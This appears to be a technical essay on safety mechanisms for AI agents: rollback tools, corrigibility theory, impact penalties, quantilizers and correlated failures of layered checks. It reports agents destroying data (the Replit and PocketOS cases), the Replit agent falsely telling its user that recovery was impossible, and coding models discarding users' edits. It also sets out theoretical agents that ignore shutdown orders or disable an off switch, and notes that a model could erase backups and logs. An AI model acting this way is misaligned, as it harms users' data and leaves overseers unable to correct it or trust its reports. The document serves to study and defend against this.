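| AgentRewind, resuming 50 runs that had failed | 8.0% | 30.0% |
| Rollback-induced reflection, household tasks (ALFWorld) | 85.8% | 94.0% |
| Rollback-induced reflection, science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 67.9% | 76.8% |
| Rollback-induced reflection, questions that require tools (GAIA) | 34.9% | 37.5% |

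In one MettleBench task, an agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files. Six of the files were deliberately damaged, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid images. An agent that could not rewind tried to recreate the damaged files but could not reproduce their original contents. Starting over after each failure recovered the files but lost the finished repair, and all 26 restarts failed. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept the repair and completed the task.

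Rewinding has to restore both the model's input and the files. When Zhuang and colleagues restored only the input, success on MettleBench fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding at all. Restoring only the files gave 65.9%. When they left out the note about the failed attempt, success was 51.2%.

The gain on MettleBench is probably larger than most users would see. Its tasks include operations that ordinary tools can't undo, such as rewriting a project's history, which favours a method that can. After each submission, the agent also learns the first requirement it failed. Real work often provides no such signal, and Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on one. On Terminal-Bench, which other researchers designed, the gain was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 25.6 on MettleBench.

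In rollback-induced reflection, a reviewer that uses the same model as the agent decides whether to rewind, rather than the agent itself. The agent can request a review, and the harness also schedules reviews, more often when a run seems to be going wrong. If the reviewer decides to rewind, the harness identifies the stretch of the run that caused the failure and then selects the latest checkpoint that avoids it.

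The method also controls what the agent remembers. It keeps the goal, facts about the environment, a history of attempts and an explanation of the latest failure, but discards claims about the agent's current situation. After a restore in a household task, "the mug was in the cabinet" may still be useful, but "I am holding the mug" may no longer be true.

On ScienceWorld, an ordinary agent had a success rate of 67.9%. Keeping these notes without restoring the world raised it to 70.5%, and restoring the world without keeping the notes raised it to 69.4%. Doing both added almost nine points. GA-Rollback, an earlier method, rewound about three times per task, compared with about once for the new method. With DeepSeek-V3, GA-Rollback did worse than an ordinary agent on all three tests, which suggests that frequent rewinding can make an agent perform worse.

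### Undoing afterwards or checking beforehand

STRATUS, a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services, undoes changes that make matters worse. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how it saves a checkpoint, makes a limited group of changes and then measures how severe the fault is. If the result is unacceptable, an undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) compares this guarantee that repairs will not make things worse to a rollback mechanism. The guarantee depends on the severity score, which is a proxy, so a change that restores the service but deletes an archive could still lower the score.

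Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, checks whether an action can be undone before the agent takes it. Experts write rules for which tools can reverse or compensate for which others, and score each undo from 0 to 1. POLAR searches these rules for a sequence that would undo the proposed action, gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step and blocks the action if that score is below 0.8. For example, suppose experts assign a confidence of 0.95 to the rule that cancelling a flight undoes a booking, and set the loss from the cancellation fee at 0.2. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.76, so POLAR blocks the booking.

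Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. On the airline tasks, it raised the average score by 0.11 to 0.18 points (out of 1) for four of the six models. But it improved scores in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. The two strongest models did worse with POLAR on the airline tasks, and one lost 0.24 points on the shop tasks. The scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so they may understate POLAR's benefits. They do show that refusing every action that lacks a good undo can prevent models from completing tasks, since customers often want such actions. A harness could instead use POLAR's search to decide which actions a person should approve.

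### What defeats recovery

Restoring a backup cannot make leaked information secret again. If an agent publishes a password, deleting the post restores the page, but anyone who read it still knows the password. The company then has to replace the password, which makes up for the leak only if nobody has already used the old one, and there is no equivalent remedy for a leaked medical record.

A local checkpoint such as AgentRewind's can't reverse a request to an outside service. Designers should check whether the service has its own undo before they give the agent access. In the study of failed runs, 92 of the 95 runs changed nothing on a shared or outside system, so designers can learn little about damage to such systems from the 35 runs that a restore would have fixed.

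A backup is useless if the action that destroys the original data also destroys the backup. This happened to PocketOS, whose hosting company stored backups on the volume that was deleted. Vanlightly recommends read-only backups, and the log of the agent's actions needs the same protection. This protection matters even more if a model works against its safeguards, because it could erase the backups and the log first.

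People also need to know, without asking the agent, that a backup works. After Replit's agent deleted the founder's database, it told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered his data. Vanlightly concludes that people or separate software may need to handle recovery, because the false beliefs that lead an agent into an error also make it harder for the agent to repair the damage.

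Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause damage. Suppose an agent pays an invoice at step 40, and the harness returns it to step 30. The agent has no memory of the payment and pays again. Conventional software prevents this by attaching a key to each payment, so the payment service ignores a second request with the same key. But Wang and colleagues point out that an agent rewrites its request each time, so a key calculated from the wording may not match. The harness should base the key on the invoice number instead and keep a list of payments that restores don't erase. Waghmare and Sufi describe a system called ACRFence that records irreversible effects for this purpose and restricts what a restored agent can retry.

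A faulty plan also remains after a restore unless something changes before the agent continues. This is why Brown and Patterson put repair between rewinding and replaying. For an agent, the repair may be a note about the failed attempt, a corrected task description or an answer from the user. If the agent fails again in the same way, the harness should stop and ask a person instead of restoring it again.

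### Does undo encourage recklessness?

Fox sees it as an advantage that undo lets people experiment without fear of permanent disaster. The same freedom could be a problem with agents. A company that trusts its backups may grant wider permissions and review fewer actions, and an agent that can undo its actions may try things it would otherwise have asked about.

Recovery can reduce losses even if people become somewhat more careless. In the earlier example of ten dangerous actions, recovery alone cut the expected loss from $500,000 to $50,000. If everyone then becomes twice as careless, the loss rises only to $100,000. But if the whole remaining loss comes from one email to customers, the undo system won't limit the damage from more mistakes of that kind. If the company feels safe enough to let the agent email customers freely, and such mistakes rise from one to eleven, the loss will be $550,000.

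The agent should therefore be free to experiment only with actions that somebody has shown to be recoverable. Irreversible actions should need the same approval as before the company installed the undo system. Limiting the number of rewinds also helps. Yu and colleagues did this, and their agents averaged fewer than 1.3 rewinds per ScienceWorld task. The harness should report every restore to the people responsible for the agent, because unreported repairs can hide how many errors the system makes.

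The tests of AgentRewind and rollback-induced reflection measured how many tasks the agents completed, not whether they took more risks. It is still unknown whether having an undo tool makes an agent more likely to attempt actions it can't undo. A company can investigate this in a test environment by giving an agent the same tasks with and without the rewind tool and counting the irreversible actions it attempts.

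## Building caution into the agent's own goals

An agent's goals affect whether it attempts actions that nobody can undo. Enforced limits and approval checks don't change those goals, so an agent with a mistaken goal may still look for a way past them. Researchers have proposed goals that would give an agent its own reasons to accept correction and avoid lasting damage, and have tested them mostly in small simulated worlds. Companies now try to train similar habits into language models using written guidelines and examples.

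### The off-switch game

Most goals give an agent a reason to keep people from switching it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Designers want an agent that lacks this reason and is still useful. In Thornley's version of the requirements, given in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the agent shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

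In the game, a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. When considering an action, it can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −30. Switching off is worth 0.

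| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | – | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect overseer | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 8 |
| Wait for an overseer who stops 13.6% of bad actions and no good ones | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 30 | 2.8 |
| Wait for an overseer who tosses a coin | 0.5 × 2 | 1 |

A perfect overseer allows an action only when it is good, so the robot learns from the decision whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such an overseer is never worse than acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, so the robot has a reason to defer without a separate rule of obedience.

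Testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6% of planted commands. Waiting for an overseer like that gains the robot only 0.8 over acting at once, so it would act alone if each question reduced its payoff by 1, or if the overseer stopped more than about 10% of good actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

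Their own model of human error assumes that people make wrong decisions mostly when little is at stake, which doesn't fit testers who approved plainly dangerous commands. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of human error and any belief the robot has about the action.

The rule for approval prompts gives the same figures, since 0.2 × 30 × c is 6 for a perfect overseer and 0.8 for the inattentive one. However, a designer applies that rule from outside the agent, but in the game the agent estimates the danger itself. Suppose the true chance of harm is 20% but an overconfident agent puts it at 2%. The agent then expects a perfect overseer to add only 0.02 × 30 = 0.6. If asking lowers the payoff by 1, the agent acts without asking, which is really worth 2, when asking would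 have been worth 7.

Making an agent as uncertain as possible can make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grew with the number of available actions.

### When the reason to defer disappears

An agent that learns more about what people want has less to gain from asking. If the robot becomes 99.9% sure that the action is good, a perfect overseer adds only 0.03 to the expected value. Once it is certain, it has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. This is a problem if the robot is wrong, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a person may know a fact about the world that the robot lacks, even when the robot knows exactly what the person values. They also point out that the off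 switch is the robot's only source of information in the game. If it had others, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises a more serious objection, that the agent's model of what people want may contain a mistake that learning cannot correct. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's example, an agent can take a modest action worth 1 or an ambitious one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which value is correct. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the agent calculates the −50 as +54.

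If the human tells the faulty agent to shut down, the agent ignores the order, because whatever it infers from the order, it expects a score of at least 2 from continuing. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average score by 2.5 points, which is more than the best possible outcome is worth, so the agent isn't worth running whatever strategy the human uses.

Carey then adds fixed code that shuts the agent down on command, whatever the agent calculates. The human can now order the modest action and shut down any agent that disobeys. This strategy earns 1 point if the agent works properly and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. The benefit disappears if the faulty agent can take a route that avoids the shutdown button.

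Rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown creates other problems. If the reward is large, the agent shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward equals what the agent would have received by continuing, even a trivial gain from avoiding the shutdown button will lead the agent to avoid it. Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module that developers can verify, in an agent that has no incentive to remove it. The module is an enforced limit and has to work even when the rest of the design contains errors.

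*Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent unsure of its reward will follow shutdown requests under certain conditions. Two of these conditions are that the agent knows everything the human has observed and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. An agent in a company can't count on either, because a manager may have heard about an outage by phone or may stop a harmless job as a precaution.

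### Inverse reward design

The off-switch game starts from an agent that is already unsure of its goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent be unsure whether the reward its designer wrote captures what she wants. The agent treats that reward as evidence of her wishes and trusts it mainly in situations like those she had in mind when writing it.

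"Inverse Reward Design" describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt paths, and writes a reward that works well on that terrain. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward doesn't penalize because she never thought of it. A robot that maximizes the reward as written may drive straight in.

Inverse reward design reasons backwards from Alice's choice. It assumes that

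probability of the written reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the training environment),

where a larger β means a more skilful designer. With no lava in the training environment, a reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour. Alice's choice therefore can't tell the robot which of them she meant.

Knowing this helps only if the robot also plans cautiously. In the next table, the robot loses 1 point per step. The straight route takes four steps and crosses one lava square, and the detour takes eight. The robot assigns equal probability to three possible values for the lava. All the numbers are invented.

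| Value of the lava square | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +100 | +96 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| −100 | −104 | −8 |
| **Average** | −4 | −8 |
| **Worst case** | −104 | −8 |

A robot that maximizes the average reward goes through the lava, just as it would with no uncertainty about the reward, while one that chooses the route with the better worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning, and their robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no way to label lava. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into the three familiar terrain types, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

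The same reasoning applies to software agents. Suppose a team tests a cleanup agent on machines that hold no customer data, and tells it to free as much disk space as possible. The instruction literally covers any customer tables the agent later encounters, but the tests give no evidence that the team would want them deleted. An agent that reasoned like the cautious robot would leave alone the first customer table it found, or ask the team whether to delete it.

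Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold, as well as bad ones. They suggest using the robot's uncertainty to choose what to ask the designer. The method also fails if none of the rewards the robot considers is close to the true one, which is a version of Carey's objection. For example, if the robot could only consider rewards based on simple colour values, it probably couldn't represent Alice's real preferences.

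### The value of keeping options open

An agent that expects to learn more has a reason to delay irreversible actions, even if it is not averse to risk. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about wild land, which people can develop later but cannot easily restore.

Suppose an agent can delete an old archive today and save $100 in storage. There is a 10% chance that somebody needs the archive, and recreating it would cost $800. Deleting it now saves $100 − 0.1 × $800 = $20 on average compared with keeping it forever. The agent could instead wait a month, until the company has prepared its accounts and knows whether it needs the archive. Waiting reduces the storage saving to $90, but the agent can then delete the archive only if nobody needs it, which saves 0.9 × $90 = $81 on average.

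Waiting is better only because somebody learns something during the month. Without new information, the agent would face the same gamble with $10 less to gain, and waiting would be worth $10. Economists call the other $71 *quasi-option value*.

### Penalties for lasting effects

Impact penalties are meant for an agent that, unlike the one in the archive example, doesn't know what might turn out to matter. They discourage the agent from closing off options in general, in the hope that the right one remains available. They approximate Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding everything the proxy omits at its present value.

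Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward:

total reward = task reward − β × d.

Here d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. For *relative reachability*,

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0).

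R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can reach s at all and 0 if it can't. The penalty therefore rises with the number of states the agent has made unreachable.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways. An agent with no penalty pushed the box into the corner. An agent penalized for being unable to return exactly to the baseline did the same, because either push leaves it on the wrong side of the box and incurs the full penalty. An agent with a relative reachability penalty pushed the box sideways.

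Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 states were reachable before the push, and that eight remain reachable after a sideways push but only four after a push into the corner. The penalties are then 0.2β and 0.6β. With β = 10, the penalty for the corner push is 4 points larger, which outweighs the 2 points lost by taking two extra steps.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure options by goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each one, Q(a) is the most the agent could still achieve towards that goal after action a. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses

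adjusted reward = task reward − λ × (sum of |Q(a) − Q(do nothing)|) / (sum of Q(do nothing)).

The penalty applies to increases in the agent's abilities as well as decreases. In one grid, the agent shuts down after two steps, too soon to reach its goal, unless it disables an off switch. Disabling the switch would help it with almost every auxiliary goal, because it can achieve nothing once it is off. Suppose the auxiliary goals are worth 2 points in total if the agent does nothing and 10 if it disables the switch. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.67 × 8/2 ≈ 2.7, more than the 1 point for reaching the goal. In the experiment, the agent left the switch alone, as they had hoped.

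Small changes to the penalty led to different misbehaviour.

| Version | Crate stays out of corner | Off switch stays on | Rescued vase stays safe | Pallet moves undisturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | yes | yes |
| Full method | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Penalizes only lost abilities | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Compares with the starting state | yes | no | yes | no |
| Compares with never having acted | yes | yes | no | yes |

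In one test, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase that was about to fall off a conveyor belt. It was also penalized for lasting effects, measured against what would have happened if it had never acted. The vase would have broken without the agent, so keeping it intact counted as a lasting effect, and the agent put it back on the belt after collecting the reward. In a similar test by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent penalized for changes from the starting state took a dish of sushi off a belt to stop a customer eating it. An office agent with this second penalty might undo a colleague's edits to keep a document as it was.

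These failures show that an impact penalty is itself a proxy. The full method compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which prevents both the vase and the sushi problems. But doing nothing can be harmful too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road that will crash if the driver does nothing. Almost anything the driver does looks acceptable by comparison, including spilling coffee in the car.

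The penalty's weight, λ, is also hard to set. If it is too low, the agent causes damage, and if it is above 1 in the grids of Turner and colleagues, the agent never finishes its task. They suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the weight while the agent works. It guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, though this doesn't rule out a single very harmful one. The method also replaces the Q-values with other scoring functions, which matters because nobody can calculate exact Q-values for a company's computer systems.

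Even so, designers can use the idea without the mathematics. For example, before a cleanup, the harness can count the files that exist in only one place and compare plans by how many of those files each would destroy.

### Quantilizers

Unlike impact penalties, quantilizers don't need a description of harm, because they keep the agent close to behaviour that people already trust. Jessica Taylor proposed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted set, such as things people have done, by their proxy reward, then picks at random from the best fraction q. An ordinary optimizer would always take the top-scoring action, which may score so well because it exploits a flaw in the proxy.

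Choosing from the best tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was in the trusted set. As long as no action has a negative cost, this gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average cost of the trusted set.

Suppose that one in 1,000 cleanups by a company's staff destroys a database, at a cost of $50,000, and that the proxy scores these cleanups highest because they free the most space.

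| Method | Chance of the disaster | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the staff (q = 1) | 0.1% | $50 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | $500 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | $5,000 |
| Always take the top score | 100% | $50,000 |

A developer can get a similar guarantee from a language model by having it draft ten plans and choosing the one with the highest score. No plan is then more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it was to be drafted in a single attempt, so the protection depends on how good the model's ordinary plans are.

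The bound also weakens over a series of decisions. If an agent quantilizes at q = 0.1 at each of three steps, a particular harmful sequence can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Ranking complete plans is safer, but the trusted set must then contain enough examples of whole tasks.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the method on three simulated tasks with faulty proxies. One task was to make a one-legged robot hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards, and an agent trained to optimize the proxy leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations beat the optimizing agent on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of the demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better at hopping, but quantilizers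 were somewhat worse at the other two tasks, a car stuck between hills and a pinball game.

The theory didn't predict this pattern. Carey shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the proxy can overstate how good an action is but can't understate it by more than a fixed amount. Of the three tasks, only pinball met this condition. The quantilizers also learned from a limited number of demonstrations and copied them imperfectly, and the guarantee covers neither problem.

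### What developers ask of current models

Developers of language models write down how they want a model to behave and train it accordingly, rather than having it calculate relative reachability or sample from a ranked list of human actions.

In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight. Because training is imperfect, a model could have mistaken beliefs or bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to find and correct them. On long tasks with little supervision, Anthropic asks Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are easy to reverse. It also asks Claude to take special care before destructive actions, when a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

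This reasoning resembles the off-switch game, but in the game the agent defers only as long as it is unsure. Anthropic wants Claude to support oversight even when Claude is confident that it is right, which addresses the problem of the fully informed agent. Training may not achieve this, because the same imperfect process has to instil both the values and the willingness to have them corrected.

OpenAI's Model Spec lists misaligned goals and execution errors among the risks it is meant to reduce. One of its examples is an assistant told to "clean up my desktop" that deletes all the files. OpenAI asks its models to control the side effects of their actions, particularly those that are hard to undo, and to stay within the scope the user has agreed to.

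### Measuring the avoidance of destructive actions

OpenAI has tested part of this approach in its coding models. According to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026), a report on the model's safety tests, the agent sometimes discarded changes that users made to files while it was working. To correct this, OpenAI trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place.

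The *destructive action avoidance* score measures how well a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions, with 1 as the best score. GPT-5-Codex scored about two thirds, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex about three quarters, and GPT-5.3-Codex nearly nine tenths.

The remaining tenth or so overstates how often the model would take destructive actions in ordinary use, because the test consists of situations that invite them. If such situations arose in two of every 1,000 actions and the model failed in 12% of them, it would take one destructive action in about 4,000. An agent that performs 10,000 actions would still take two or three destructive ones.

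It is also unclear whether the improvement extends to other kinds of destruction. The training rewarded the model for preserving a user's edits, and the test measures much the same thing. A model could learn this well and still delete a storage volume that it wrongly believes is a test copy, since no user is editing the volume. Developers can check by testing the model on kinds of destruction absent from its training.

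### Trained judgement and external limits

Trained caution can cover situations for which nobody wrote a rule. Krakovna and colleagues contrast a robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room with one that breaks eggs for an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, so a fixed rule against irreversible actions would forbid the omelette too. A model that understands the request can tell the two apart. Unlike a permission system, it can also notice when an instruction probably isn't meant literally. When an agent decides against dangerous actions, reviewers also have fewer of them to catch.

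But a model's caution fails when the model misunderstands the situation, just as Carey's faulty agent sees no reason to shut down. Trained judgement is therefore enough only for actions whose worst outcome would be tolerable. Other actions need an enforced limit.

Developers can also reduce the penalty an agent receives for being cautious. In the off-switch game, stopping is worth 0 and a harmful action is worth −30, so a robot in doubt has good reason to wait. Right-or-wrong grading removes this difference because it scores a paused task no better than a ruined one. Developers can restore the difference by giving some credit for well-timed questions, but the credit must depend on whether the question was needed, or the agent will learn to ask about everything.

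## How safeguards fail together and under training pressure

No safeguard stops every dangerous action, so designers combine several. This helps less when the safeguards miss the same actions. Training can also weaken a safeguard, because a model may learn to favour the kinds of action the safeguard misses.

### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose three checks review every action, any of them can block it, and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1% of dangerous actions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

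The crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet reasoned in a similar way on May 5, 1983. They were flying from Miami to Nassau with 172 people aboard when the gauges showed no oil in any of the three engines. The crew radioed that the gauges were probably faulty, since the chance of all three engines losing their oil was almost nil. But the night before, mechanics had fitted a part to each engine without the part's oil seals. They had then run each engine for 10 seconds to check for leaks, but a leak took at least 30 seconds to appear. All three engines stopped. The crew restarted one and landed safely.

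Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, which the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines as multiple failures from shared root causes. The usual way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. The model splits each component's failure rate λ into two parts:

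λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

The first part covers failures that affect one component alone, and the second covers failures from a shared cause, which in this model are assumed to disable every component at once. β is the share of a component's failures that have a shared cause.

The same split works for checks. If each of n checks misses a share m of dangerous actions, then

chance that all n checks miss ≈ βm + [(1 − β)m]ⁿ.

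With m = 10% and β = 10%, the shared cause makes all the checks miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of dangerous actions. Each check also misses 9% for other reasons, and these misses coincide by chance on 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.07% of dangerous actions. The total is about 1.1%, eleven times the rate for independent checks.

| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses share a cause |
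|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

With β at 10%, a fourth check barely lowers the total, and no number of checks brings it below 1%. Halving β to 5% would cut the total for three checks to 0.6%. Each extra check also blocks some harmless actions. If each check wrongly blocks 1% of them and the errors are independent, three checks together block about 3%.

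The harness could instead block an action only when at least two of the three checks flag it. This would cut false blocks to about 0.03% but raise the miss rate to 3.3%. The shared cause accounts for 1 percentage point of the miss rate under either rule. Rausand and Lundteigen point out the same property in the formulas for industrial safety systems in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a university lecture.

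Experts usually estimate β. Under IEC 61508, engineers answer 37 questions on topics such as separation and training, and the score sets β between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores seem arbitrary. The beta-factor model can also overstate the risk, because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every check, when a real one may defeat only two of three.

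### Reason's layers and Perrow's objection

In *Human error*, an article for doctors, Reason (2000) compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up.

The psychologist James Reason attributed the holes to two causes. *Active failures* are errors by people in direct contact with the system, such as approving a bad command during review, and their effects are usually brief. *Latent conditions* come from earlier decisions by designers and managers. They can lie dormant for years and leave lasting holes.

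A latent condition can easily become a shared cause of failure. Suppose a company's inventory lists db-2 as a test database, although customers now depend on it. The agent reads the inventory and decides to wipe db-2. The automated check consults the same inventory, the approval prompt shows a person the label "test", and the backup program skips test databases. The one outdated entry creates a weakness in every layer. But Reason also notes that people can find and correct latent conditions before an accident, whereas the specific forms of active failures are often hard to foresee.

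In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that typical precautions, such as adding layers of safeguards, make a system more complex and may help create new kinds of accident. His main case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which over half of the reactor's core melted. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow writes that four failures combined in a way nobody had foreseen, although operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. One was the failure of a newly installed safety device.

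Perrow considered such accidents rare but inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in unexpected ways, and *tightly coupled*, so that a failure spreads before anybody can intervene.

Safeguards around an agent can interact unexpectedly too. Suppose an agent has to free space on a full disk, and the storage service delays every deletion by 48 hours. The agent deletes some old logs, but the free space doesn't change because the service is still holding them. The agent concludes that it hasn't deleted enough and deletes everything its permissions cover. The delay gives people 48 hours to notice, but without it the agent would have stopped after deleting the logs.

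Perrow's two properties also help a designer choose between safeguards. Removing a permission makes the system simpler. A delay loosens the coupling because it gives people time to act, even though it caused confusion in the disk example. Adding another model to review the agent's work adds a part that can interact with the others. In his 1981 article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow accepted that safety systems and backups help prevent accidents, but held that the complexity of such systems outruns all controls.

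*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarizes three ways that extra protection can backfire, as described by the political scientist Scott Sagan. The added safeguard may share a fault with the existing ones, people may check less carefully because others are checking too, or they may take more risks because they feel protected. Norman's example of careless checking is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had helped review before it crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down.

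The evidence for Sagan's argument is mixed. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a security system and found support for two of the three hypotheses. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and do not rule out a substantial benefit from adding more. A company can test whether reviewers become careless when they know an automated check came first. It can plant dangerous commands, as Anthropic did, tell only half the reviewers that the commands have already passed an automated check, and compare how many each half stops.

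### Models that make the same mistakes

A second language model added as a safeguard to review the first may miss its errors, because language models tend to make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Their errors matched more often when the models were individually accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture.

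*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

Improving both of the agent's reviewers could therefore make them miss more as a pair. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions, and a tenth of those misses have a shared cause. Both reviewers then miss 1% + 0.81%, or about 1.8%, of dangerous actions. If newer models each miss only 5%, but half of those misses have a shared cause, both miss 2.5% + 0.06%, or about 2.6%. These figures are invented, and the studies do not give a value for β, the shared fraction, for dangerous actions.

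Using models from several companies may not reduce errors much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. If the three models' errors are about equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, rather than the 67% expected if their errors were independent.

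The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share their reasoning, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The human figure also comes from separate research, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

A different kind of model may also share the errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative for grading answers against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when set to reason at length. A second decision model, from another company, also made correlated errors on six of seven sets of graded answers. The criteria may be part of the cause. If they leave a convention unstated, every judge that reads them literally will differ from the human graders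 in the same way. The study could not separate this from other explanations, such as similar training.

All four studies concern answers, forecasts or grades, not dangerous tool calls. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is more directly relevant, though it compares an automated check with human testers. Both missed 110 of the commands, compared with about 100 if their misses had been independent. The excess of about 10 is small, but it could not have been more than about 16, because the check missed only 116 commands in total.

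### What makes a check independent

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause and a *coupling factor*, whatever exposes several components to it. In the db-2 example, the root cause is the outdated entry, and the coupling factor is that every safeguard relies on the same inventory. The company can correct the entry, but other entries will become outdated. Removing the coupling factor protects against those as well.

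| What the safeguards share | How they fail together | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Everything relies on an inventory that lists db-2 as a test database | One check reads the latest entries in db-2 |
| Method | The agent and its reviewer both read "sounds good" as permission | A plain rule accepts only a reply that names the action and its target |
| Training | Two similar models make the same wrong guess about what a command will do | The harness runs the command in an isolated copy and compares the files |
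| Credentials | One login can delete the data, the backups and the log | Each is in a separate account |

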